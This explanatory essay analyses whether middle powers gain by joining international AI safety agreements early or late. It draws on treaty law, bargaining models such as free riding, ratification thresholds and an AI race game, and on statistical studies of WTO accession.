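# When States Gain by Joining International AI Safety Agreements Early or Late

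## What joining early or late means, and what a state can gain

In an international AI safety agreement, governments accept common rules or commitments about how people build, test and use artificial intelligence. Governments rarely all join at once. Some write the text, some sign it in the first weeks, and others join years later or stay out. A state that takes part from the start may help write the rules, while one that waits may be paid to join, or may find the terms fixed and existing members controlling entry. AI agreements are too recent to show which happens more often, so most of the evidence comes from older agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, the ozone layer and the climate.

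Middle powers face the hardest choice. A middle power here is any state other than the United States and China that cannot set the course of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) alone, but has a link in the supply chain, a market, expertise or diplomatic weight that others want. The term has no settled meaning. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, defines it as "a country of international influence that is not the US or China". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its middle powers host no frontier developer, so they cannot regulate a model at the point where a company creates it, but their market, regional influence or rule-making gives them some control over how companies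 deploy it. The paper does not use economic rank because that would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in its sample. Under its definition, a country stops being a middle power once one of its companies reaches the frontier. The broader definition used here still includes that country, which suits a question about bargaining because a frontier company is one more asset.

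Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American technology companies depend on lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But these suppliers cannot match American spending. Five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, while the European Union's plan for large AI computing centres comes to about 30 billion euros, most of which private investors have yet to provide.

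At the end of 2026, states face a choice between joining early and joining late because AI rules are at several stages at once. One new organisation already has its founding signatories, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports that twenty countries and the European Union want to explore a body that would set and enforce standards. In November, negotiators in Geneva extended talks on AI weapons by two years, without the firm commitment some had wanted, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Meanwhile, the United States and China settle some matters between themselves, and other governments have begun to complain about who writes the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the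 UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's warning that the pacing of frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In a March report on AI governance, Chatham House (2026) judged global coordination close to impossible for now and urged states to prepare for the aftermath of an AI crisis. Even if that is right, a government would benefit from knowing before the crisis whether it wants to join an agreement at the start.

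### The life of an agreement

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general law for treaties between states, defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text of a treaty. Adoption settles the wording. By default, it requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting, but an international conference can adopt a text with the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The voting rule matters a good deal to a small state, which can hold up the text alone if everyone must agree but can be outvoted if two thirds are enough.

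Signature comes next, and is usually only a limited commitment. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, a signature "expresses the willingness of the signatory State to continue the treaty-making process", according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

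Ratification is a signatory's agreement to be bound by a treaty. The UN handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) explains that the time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty binds it only once the treaty enters into force. Negotiators choose the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications followed by a delay. A 1956 convention against slavery required two ratifications, while the 2003 tobacco convention required forty and then a ninety-day wait. If negotiators set no condition, every negotiating state must ratify, a rule so impractical that it has never applied to any treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General.

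A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines as accepting the chance "to become a party to a treaty already negotiated and signed by other states". Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, so the latecomer has the same obligations as the founders, even though it may never have seen the text in draft.

Joining early gives a state a second chance to shape the text if the treaty is amended, and sometimes the option of staying on the older terms. Under the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty has its own procedure, every state that has consented to be bound may help decide on and negotiate an amendment. A state that has only signed has no such right. An existing party that does not accept an amendment keeps its old obligations, while a state that joins after the amendment has taken effect becomes a party to the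 amended treaty unless it declares otherwise.

Many treaties have a clause that lets parties withdraw. Without one, a party can leave only if the negotiators meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. A government unsure how a technology will develop risks less by joining early if it can leave later.

### Four meanings of "early"

"Joining early" can mean helping to draft an agreement, being among the first to sign it, ratifying it before it enters into force, or complying with it before any state is required to. A state can do any of these without the others, and each offers different gains.

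A state can change a treaty's wording during drafting. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee behind the Council of Europe's AI convention only in 2025, after the negotiators had adopted the text. By then, neither government could influence the wording. No African state had taken part in the negotiation.

Signing first puts a country on the list of founders, which may bring some prestige. More usefully, signing is an easy way to secure the legal right to become a party later. Where latecomers need the approval of existing members, a state that signed within the permitted period can normally ratify years afterwards without it.

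A state that ratifies a treaty before it enters into force takes on more, because its ratification helps bring the treaty into effect. It may also get a vote that signatories lack. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, states that have ratified can meet to decide how to speed up the treaty's entry into force, while those that have only signed attend as observers. But ratifying early weakens a state's bargaining position. Other states may offer something to a state whose consent they need, but they have much less reason to once it has ratified.

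Complying first means following the rules before they bind, or without joining at all. Some treaties reward this. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, governments that applied the text provisionally could help decide whether to put it into force among themselves, in whole or in part. Under other treaties, early compliance earns no vote, and it may weaken a state's bargaining position, since other governments are unlikely to offer concessions for conduct they already have. Early compliance with an AI agreement would also require new law in most countries. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions across twenty middle-power jurisdictions were binding, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

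A state can also shape an agreement's text without ever joining. The United States helped negotiate the statute of the International Criminal Court, signed it in 2000, and gave notice in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party. Counting members would therefore miss some of the states that most influenced the wording. It would also overstate some founders' influence, because a government can attend every session and get nothing it asked for.

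### Rules, exemptions and enforcement

Whether early joining pays depends on what a state wants from the agreement. Three outcomes matter here.

A state has influence over rules when its actions change the text of an agreement or a later decision made under it. This influence is hard to observe, since a clause that matches a government's wishes may have been adopted only because stronger states wanted it too.

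An exemption is a permission, a delay or a lighter duty for one state or class of states. Negotiators can write one into the text, which favours the states that take part in the negotiations. A state can also try to create its own by entering a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies some provision as it applies to that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations at accession as well as at signature or ratification, so latecomers formally have the same right to enter them. However, the negotiators can prohibit reservations altogether, and no state may enter one that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. If the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation must normally accept the reservation, so a late applicant needs the approval of a body that earlier joiners already belong to. A reservation also reduces the other parties' obligations to the reserving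 state to the same extent.

Enforcement covers who inspects, who judges and who faces punishment. General treaty law provides very little of it. If one party commits a serious breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party especially harmed by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Anything stronger, such as inspectors with a right of entry, must be written into the treaty, which is one reason it matters who drafts it. A state that stays out avoids these obligations, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, but it also has no say in who the inspectors are.

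These outcomes can conflict. A government that drafts a strict inspection system and ratifies it immediately gains influence, but its laboratories will also be among the first inspected.

### Clauses that make dates matter

Most of the advantage or penalty of joining early or late comes from a few kinds of clause, and few of these depend only on the date a state joins.

A cut-off date in a treaty bases a state's status on what it had done before that date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China had done so, and they kept that status even though they did not join until 1992. The clause rewarded early testing, regardless of when a state joined.

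A ratification threshold keeps a treaty from entering into force until enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55, including industrialised states with at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The test-ban treaty needs ratification from all 44 states listed in its annex, and thirty years after it opened for signature it has still not entered into force. Drafters set these thresholds so that the states crucial to a treaty are in it from the outset, but according to the United Nations handbook, the thresholds normally cause delay. They also let some states block the whole agreement by waiting to ratify.

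Some agreements reserve seats on their governing council for certain members. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A technologically advanced state that joins late may therefore get a seat for which a less advanced founding member would not qualify.

Admission by consensus penalises lateness itself, because each existing member can refuse a newcomer or demand concessions. Under a 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq, for example, a state outside the UN's regional commission for Western Asia can join only after every party that belongs to the commission has approved.

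Grace periods let some members comply later than others. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting substances ten extra years to comply, regardless of when they joined.

Trade bans on outsiders forbid members to trade the goods covered by the agreement with non-members. This makes trade with members an excludable benefit, meaning one that members can deny to outsiders, so free riding (staying out while still benefiting from others' restraint) becomes less attractive. A latecomer loses this trade only until it joins.

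### Treaties, export-control groups and declarations

Many of these rules and procedures are specific to binding treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "declaration" may be binding and an "agreement" may not be. Many of the arrangements that govern dangerous technology are not treaties.

Export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime are informal. Their members agree on common lists of sensitive goods, and each applies the lists through its own licensing laws. There is no treaty to ratify, and states have no right to join. Early members decide by consensus who else can join, so the date of joining matters more than it does in most treaties.

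A political declaration creates no legal duty. A government can usually endorse it late without legal consequences, or leave without notice, so the main advantage of joining early is influence over the drafting. Signing can still have political consequences. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department but could not establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the draft stated that signing one American-led AI declaration was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". If Washington maintains that position, a government could lose its place in one agreement because it signed another early, even though neither the declaration nor the letter would legally bind it.

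## What bargaining models predict about early and late joiners

A bargaining model assigns each state a payoff for every possible outcome and predicts what each state would do if it cared only about its own payoff. Since the payoffs are usually invented, a model can show why a state might wait, but not how long a real government should. The models' predictions also differ, mostly because of different assumptions about what happens to a state that stays outside an agreement.

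### Free riding

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. A treaty is self-enforcing if its members would rather stay than leave. Both of Barrett's models imply that such treaties achieve little when many states share the problem.

Suppose there are ten identical states, and each state that follows a set of rules loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would comply alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten complied, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

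Now suppose some of the states form an agreement and comply only if compliance leaves them better off as a group. Three members would each get 3 at a cost of 3.5, so they would not comply. Four members would each get 4 and net 0.5, so they would. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop complying and the leaver would get nothing. The six outsiders also get 4 each, but at no cost. A fifth state would net only 1.5 by joining, compared with 4 by staying out, so it waits. The ten states together net 26, compared with 65 if all of them complied.

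The four members could promise to pay a fifth state to join, but each would have good reason to break that promise. The fifth state would lose 2.5 by joining and the four members would gain 1 each, so a total payment between 2.5 and 4 would leave all five better off if everyone kept to the deal. Once the fifth state joined, however, the agreement could continue without any one of the original four. A member that left would then get 4, while one that stayed would get at most 0.875 after paying its share. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* concludes more generally that if states carry out only those threats and promises that serve their interests at the time, compensating payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation they sustain.

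In this model, the founders do worst. Joining early makes sense only for a state without which the agreement would fail, and every state would prefer that others be the ones to join. A government that expects other countries to keep dangerous AI models off the market has a similar reason to leave joining to others, since its citizens are safer whether or not it signs.

### A benefit that members can withhold

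The prediction reverses if the agreement offers a benefit reserved for members. Suppose each member also receives 0.6 for every state in the agreement, including itself, perhaps through trade or shared technology. The fifth state would still get 4 by staying out. If it joined, it would get 5 from compliance and 3 from the new benefit, minus 3.5, for a net of 4.5. It would therefore gain 0.5 by joining, and each later state would gain more than the one before.

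| State deciding whether to join | Payoff outside | Payoff inside, without the extra benefit | Payoff inside, with it | Gain from joining, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Sixth | 5 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Eighth | 7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Tenth | 9 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

The tipping point is therefore four members, beyond which every outsider gains by joining. With fewer members, the agreement can stall. Three members would each net 1.3 and keep the agreement going, but a fourth state would get 2.9 by joining and 3 by staying out. If it considered only its immediate payoff, it would stay out, and the other six would never join.

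Barrett describes trade sanctions on non-members, like those in the ozone treaty, as changing the kind of game that states are playing. With sanctions in place, each state wants to join if enough others do. Members still bear the cost of compliance, but sanctions make staying out more expensive.

The payment a latecomer can demand falls sharply at the tipping point. Without the extra benefit, the fifth state needs at least 2.5 to make up for what it loses by joining. With the benefit, it needs nothing and would pay up to 0.5 to join, and the tenth would pay up to 3.5. A state that wants payment should therefore bargain over joining just before the tipping point. In the stalled treaty of three, the fourth state needs only 0.1, but its entry would bring in everyone else and raise each existing member's payoff from 1.3 to 12.5. The members would pay a great deal for that if necessary, but a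 state could expect more than about 0.1 only if no other state could take its place. Any of the seven outsiders could be the fourth member, so competition between them would probably push the price back towards 0.1.

A state that holds out past the tipping point might still win a concession, because the nine members would gain a total of 14.4 if it joined as the tenth. But if these payoffs are yearly, the tenth state loses 3.5 for each year it holds out.

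All this assumes that members would shut outsiders out, even though each member loses 0.6 for every state excluded. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Outsiders who expect the members to relent will wait, as they did when there was no benefit to withhold.

### Joining an agreement one dislikes

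The political scientist Lloyd Gruber thinks that agreements often leave outsiders worse off, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined the North American Free Trade Agreement although they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. They joined because they feared that their neighbours would go ahead without them, not because anyone bullied them.

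Suppose a state gets a payoff of 5 a year before any agreement exists. Two other states then make a deal that diverts trade away from it, so that it gets 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. It joins, even though this leaves it worse off than before the deal, because it can no longer trade freely with its neighbours on the old terms. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power" and explains that many of the states that benefit from such an arrangement would still benefit if the losers left.

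This gives latecomers very little to bargain with, because the founders would do well without them. Early joining helps only if the founders will adjust the terms for states that take part in the drafting. If taking part raises a state's payoff inside the agreement from 3 to 3.5, it is worth doing, but the state loses its original payoff of 5 either way. By Gruber's argument, a rush of late accessions may mean that outsiders like an agreement, or only that its existence has made staying out worse.

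It is less clear how often founders can ignore everyone else. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, gives most weight to the states that are least unhappy without an institution, or that can remove the status quo as an option. But even powerful states usually want weaker ones to take part. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful states write legal safeguards into founding agreements to win weaker states' support, because cooperation without those states tends to be less effective and less legitimate. If so, weak states have some leverage when an agreement is being founded.

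An excluded state may also gain by making trouble from outside. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) argues that the United States first kept control of the trade order by making its institutions exclusive, then admitted excluded states to quiet their opposition. *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (Rosecrance, 2001) praises Gruber's explanation of why states join but disagrees with his account of why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power seems most plausible where the founders already control what outsiders need, and much less plausible where the founders need something from outsiders, such as chipmaking equipment.

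### Starting with a few committed states

Founders may also have good reasons to keep some states out at first. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that agreements that start small "will tend to become deeper in a cooperative sense" than those with many initial members. A deep agreement demands large changes in behaviour. Gilligan (2004) recounts the argument using the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community in the 1950s. On this account, the six founders would have had to settle for a shallower treaty if they had included states less keen on integration.

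Majority voting illustrates how early joiners can shape an agreement. If seven states want rules of strictness 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and all negotiate together, they settle on 4, the middle state's preference. If the three strictest states start alone, they settle on 8, and the others can then accept that level or stay out.

But once all seven states are members, the same majority can vote the level back down to 4, unless the founders require unanimity for changes or admit each state only when it has come to want strict rules itself. Trade institutions provide some evidence of this dilution. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that both the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, had their deepest effect when they had the fewest members. This fits the first half of the argument better than the second, because it suggests that starting small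 did not keep either institution deep as it grew.

A state that wants strict rules should join early and help decide who joins next. A state that wants weak rules should also join early if the founders will admit it, because its vote has the most influence before the standard is set. A state that cannot yet meet a strict standard but expects to later does better to wait. This argument assumes that all members follow the same standard. If a treaty lets members accept different duties, a reluctant member need not weaken the others' obligations, so the founders have less reason to exclude it.

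### Why lasting agreements are worth a fight

States committed to cooperating can still disagree about terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states usually have several possible deals to choose from, each better than no deal, and must agree on one before they can enforce it. He therefore objects to treating cooperation as a single choice between keeping and breaking a deal.

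In Fearon's model, two states face two possible deals. Each prefers a different one and can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Fearon models this as a "war of attrition", a contest won by whoever waits longer. While they hold out, both states go without the benefits of cooperation. After one gives in, an enforcement phase begins, in which either state can cheat and the other can retaliate by ending cooperation for good.

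Economists who study such agreements usually regard a long future as helpful. A state that cares about the years ahead will not cheat today, because it would lose too much later. Fearon accepts this but points out that a long future also makes the better deal worth more. A small advantage that lasts for decades can justify a long delay. When the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

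(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x is what the first state gets under its preferred deal, y is what it gets under the rival deal, c₁ and c₂ are each side's costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which states discount the future. As r approaches zero, so that next year matters almost as much as this year, the expected delay grows without limit. It shrinks when the two deals are similar or when going without one is costly.

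In Fearon's worked case, a state's gain over having no agreement is 20 percent larger under the better deal than under the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. They reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the least efficient version of the contest. At a 5 percent discount rate, the same formula gives about 39 percent.

States rarely know how badly the other side needs a deal, so Fearon also considers a version of the model in which each state knows its own cost of delay but knows only that the other's lies between 1 and 2. The lower a state's cost, the longer it holds out. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a cost of 1.5 would wait about four years and one with a cost of 1.1 about seventeen. Holding out signals a low cost of delay, because a state that badly needed an agreement would give in sooner. This favours holding out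 only for governments that have little need of the agreement.

Two features of AI agreements may weaken the incentive to hold out. First, rules about particular models or computing thresholds may soon go out of date, and Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains will last only a short time. States have more reason to fight over a new organisation's voting rules, which could matter for decades. Second, many AI agreements are not binding. Fearon argues that if states expect an agreement to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms and may sign something vague.

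The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, while real negotiators can compromise between them. When states know each other's interests and can make any offer, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they lack this knowledge, Fearon notes, long standoffs are possible but not certain. Problems may also arise after states sign. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) models states that repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. A longer future leads to worse outcomes in this model because shifts in strength make it harder for the states to commit to a division, and Tingley's experiment supported the prediction. If AI capabilities shift quickly between countries, a government should be wary of giving up much for terms that a stronger partner may soon want to reopen.

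### The state that a treaty cannot do without

A ratification threshold can give a state far more leverage than its size suggests. Suppose a treaty takes effect when states with 60 percent of some activity have ratified it, and four states account for 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent. If the largest ratifies, either of the next two can complete the 60 percent, and the smallest state's ratification makes no difference. If the largest refuses, the other three together account for exactly 60 percent. Each is then pivotal, meaning the treaty cannot take effect without it, and the smallest can demand as much as the others. Russia gained this kind of leverage over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it.

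A state's leverage therefore depends on what others have already done. The smallest state cannot know whether its ratification will be valuable or worthless until the largest state decides, so if it ratifies at once, it gives up the chance to find out before committing.

Thresholds can also stop free riding. In the ten-state example without the extra benefit, suppose the treaty takes effect only when all ten have ratified. Each state gets 6.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it refuses, so none gains by staying out. But the last state to ratify can block the other nine states' combined gain of 58.5, and may ask for a large share of it.

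That threat has a weakness, because the other nine could change the condition and go ahead without the holdout, netting 5.5 each. The holdout would then get a benefit of 9 at no cost, at least until other members saw that they could do the same. One of Barrett's 1994 models accounts for this problem by counting only punishments that states would not later agree to cancel. States would probably cancel a punishment that let an entire treaty fail because of one absentee. A pivotal state should therefore settle while the others would still rather pay it than rewrite the rules.

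A veto over later decisions gives a state leverage that lasts after ratification, unlike leverage over entry into force. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with built-in security hardware that could prove how their owners had used them, or enforce agreed limits. In one design, a group of states must approve updates to the chips' rules. If there are three approvers and a majority must agree to extend the existing rules, any two could block an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome this leverage, since it could force a fairer division of benefits or higher safety standards. A state offered a role as an approver when the agreement is founded might gain more by accepting it than by bargaining over its signature.

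### The value of waiting to find out

Most of the states in the examples so far have known what the agreement would be worth to them. But a government considering AI rules may not know whether they will protect its citizens at low cost or severely damage its industry. If it will know more in a year, waiting has what economists call option value, because the government can still join if things go well and avoid the loss if they go badly.

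Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to a state, and the state will learn which after a year. Joining now also brings an immediate gain of 1, perhaps from a say in the first decisions. If members cannot leave, joining now is worth 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the state joins only in the good case, so it should wait even though joining now has a positive expected value.

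An exit clause can make joining early the better choice. If the state can leave after a year and lose only 1 by doing so, joining now is worth 1 + 5 − 0.5 = 5.5, slightly more than waiting. With these numbers, joining early is better as long as the loss from leaving is less than 2. That loss may come from a notice period, reduced trade or damaged relations with the remaining members, so a clause that looks generous may still not make joining early worthwhile.

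Worse terms for latecomers would also reduce the value of waiting. If those terms lowered the state's payoff from joining late by 4 in the good case, waiting would be worth 3, the same as joining now without a right to leave. Founders who want more members at the start can therefore offer latecomers worse terms or make exit easier, which seems the gentler method. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* makes a related argument that flexibility in trade agreements is a rational response to uncertainty.

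However, easy exit does not solve free riding. Barrett's models already assume that states can leave, which is why the agreements in them stay so small. A member that can leave easily is also less valuable to its partners, who may offer it fewer concessions.

### Leaders and laggards in an AI race

Aarne and Petrie apply bargaining theory directly to AI. Their model has two powers that can either keep to an agreement on AI development or race each other. They set the value of cooperation, U(C), at 1 for each side. The value of winning the race, U(W), is higher. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

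U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P(doom) of at least 10 percent. They base the P(doom) figure partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. At those limits, racing is worth 1.35 times the chance of winning, so a state keeps to the agreement if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 74 percent.

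Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join in the same way, except that one side may already be ahead. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, which is more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement, so it stays out unless someone pays it to join. They note that such a leader might still join under other plausible values. By the same calculation, it would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent.

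Otherwise, the laggard can offer concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The laggard expects only 1.35 × 0.2 = 0.27 from a race, so if the two sides can transfer value without loss, it could give up as much as 0.73 and be no worse off. The leader needs only slightly more than 0.08. The size of the concession would depend on who can hold out longer, as in Fearon's model. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the minimum concession rises to about 0.22. A laggard that is falling further behind should therefore try to settle early, while a leader that is pulling ahead gains by waiting if it can tolerate the risk.

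Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33 percent here. Their paper mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/U(W), or 67 percent, so cooperation is easier to sustain than their rule suggests. However, they acknowledge that most states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, and a model that allowed for this would make racing somewhat more attractive.

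This game leaves out middle powers, but some could affect its result. For example, the countries that supply advanced chipmaking equipment could join the agreement early and refuse to supply a state that stayed out. If that cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 70 percent, racing would be worth only about 0.95 to the leader, and it would join without payment. This would benefit the laggard considerably, so the suppliers could reasonably ask for something in return before committing themselves.

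### Where the models disagree

Each model recommends early or late joining under different conditions.

| Model | Joining early pays when | Waiting pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | The agreement would fail without the state | Enough others will comply anyway |
| Excludable benefit | Membership has passed the tipping point | Membership is just short of it and no other state can fill the place |
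| Go-it-alone power | Founders will adjust the terms for states that help draft them | Excluded states can cause the founders enough trouble |
| Starting small | The state cares how strict the rules are and the founders will admit it | The state cannot yet meet the standard but expects to |
| Hard bargaining over a lasting deal | Delay is costly for the state, or the deal will not last | The state can live without a deal longer than its rival |
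| Ratification threshold | Other states could complete the threshold instead, or founders get a lasting veto | The treaty cannot take effect without the state |
| Uncertainty | Leaving is cheap, or latecomers get worse terms | Leaving is costly and better information is coming |
| AI treaty-entry game | The state is behind and losing ground | The state is ahead and the laggard can pay more later |

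Which model to use for a particular government depends first on whether staying out would leave it better or worse off than before the agreement existed. The free-riding model is a reasonable starting point if the government would be better off, while Gruber's model probably fits better if it would be worse off.

Most of these models assume that states accept or refuse a finished agreement, so they largely leave out the chance to help draft it, which may be the main reason to join early. A government with good lawyers and technical experts might gain more from drafting than any of these models predict.

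Bargaining models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges that negotiations often drag on because the issues are complicated, scientists disagree, or leaders need time to build support at home. A late ratification may therefore not be a bargaining tactic. A government can also weaken its own position before it signs, because its threat to stay out becomes less believable if its companies invest heavily in the expectation that it will join.

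Fearon's model and the AI treaty-entry game both have two players, but Barrett calls it a "gross error" to assume that only two countries play such games, and sees a large difference even between two players and three. The worked examples also leave out rival agreements. A middle power that can choose between an American-led agreement and a Chinese-led one might get a better offer from each, or might find that joining one rules out joining the other.

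## What statistical studies of treaty membership show

Membership records can show, at least in part, how often late joiners have been worse off for waiting, which bargaining models cannot. The best records come from the world trade system, where most latecomers negotiate their own terms. There is less research on nuclear arms control, and most of it covers when states joined rather than what they got for joining. In both fields, the effect of timing is hard to isolate because states choose when to join, and those that join early differ from those that wait.

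### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose a treaty bans a dangerous weapon but changes no state's behaviour. Of 100 states, 50 have peaceful neighbours, and one in ten of these will try to build the weapon whether or not it joins. The other 50 have a hostile neighbour, and five in ten of these will try. States with peaceful neighbours give up little by joining, so 40 of them join early, along with only 10 of the threatened states.

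| Type of state | Early joiners | Early joiners that try to build the weapon | Other states | Other states that try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful neighbours | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Hostile neighbour | 10 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 50 | 9 (18%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

A researcher who compared the totals would conclude that the treaty had more than halved the number of weapons programmes, even though it had no effect. This is selection bias, because the circumstances that led states to join early also made them less likely to want the weapon.

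If the researcher knows which states have hostile neighbours, they can compare early joiners with other states that face similar threats. Among states with peaceful neighbours, 10 percent try to build the weapon whether or not they joined early, and among threatened states 50 percent do, so the apparent effect of joining early disappears. But this comparison does not account for differences the researcher cannot observe, such as a cabinet's private decision never to build a bomb.

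Jana von Stein's 2005 article *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examines whether treaties change what their members do (constrain) or only separate out the states that would have behaved that way anyway (screen). It studies a commitment that states make to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Earlier research had concluded that the commitment changed governments' conduct. Von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the conduct that followed, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own.

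The same bias can distort estimates of whether states gain by waiting. If states that can do without an agreement both wait longer and win better terms, late joiners will look successful, but a state that badly needs the agreement would gain nothing by waiting. The bias can also make waiting look worse than it is. If the last states to join are the ones that members trust least, their terms will be harsh, but those terms might have been just as harsh ten years earlier.

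### The price of entering the trade system late

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1948 with 23 countries, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995. A country that wants to join the WTO negotiates with a working party, a committee open to any interested member. Members usually approve the result by consensus. In *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, Neumayer (2013) argues that members join these committees to delay the applicant or extract concessions from it.

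In WTO accession talks, the applicant makes the concessions and the members mostly judge whether they are enough, whereas in ordinary trade talks each side lowers some barriers in return for the other's cuts. Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, studied what eighteen recent entrants had to concede, product by product. With each product's earlier level of protection and a range of national characteristics held constant, the countries with the most valuable markets had to open them the most, even though a large market is an advantage in ordinary trade talks.

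Middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members demanded less of the poorest applicants, and the richest had the expertise to bargain well. Pelc also found that democracies opened up more overall than other entrants but resisted more in their key industries.

Pelc's data cover many products but only eighteen countries, so the finding about income rests on a small number of cases. All eighteen completed the process, so the sample excludes any government that gave up because it found the terms intolerable. It may therefore leave out the harshest demands.

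Joining the WTO also became harder over time. *The political economy of WTO accession* (Jones, 2009) found that as more countries completed the process, later applicants waited longer, accepted more commitments on rules and agreed to lower ceilings on their tariffs. Jones suggests that members learned from each case how much they could demand. Another possible explanation is that the easier applicants finished first. Both may be true, but only the first gives a government a reason to apply sooner, because under the second a difficult applicant would have had trouble at any date.

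Entry was slow even with restraint over terms. Evenett and Primo Braga (2005), in *WTO Accession*, note that Cambodia, one of the least developed countries, joined in 2004, almost ten years after it applied.

China's entry shows how much members could ask for. According to *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017), China applied in 1986, and the talks advanced quickly, with members asking for only moderate reforms. Members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. When the talks resumed in 1992, members wanted far more, and China did not join until 2001.

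By the time China joined the WTO, it had to accept several obligations beyond the organization's ordinary rules. For fifteen years, its accession protocol let other members ignore Chinese prices and costs when they calculated anti-dumping duties, which made high duties easier to justify. For twelve years, they could restrict surges of Chinese imports under a looser test than usual. China also agreed to special annual reviews of its compliance for eight years, with a final review by the tenth. It gave up export taxes on all but a short list of products, although general trade rules allow such taxes. When China later taxed exports of rare earths, WTO judges ruled that it could not use the general exceptions for health and conservation to justify breaking that promise.

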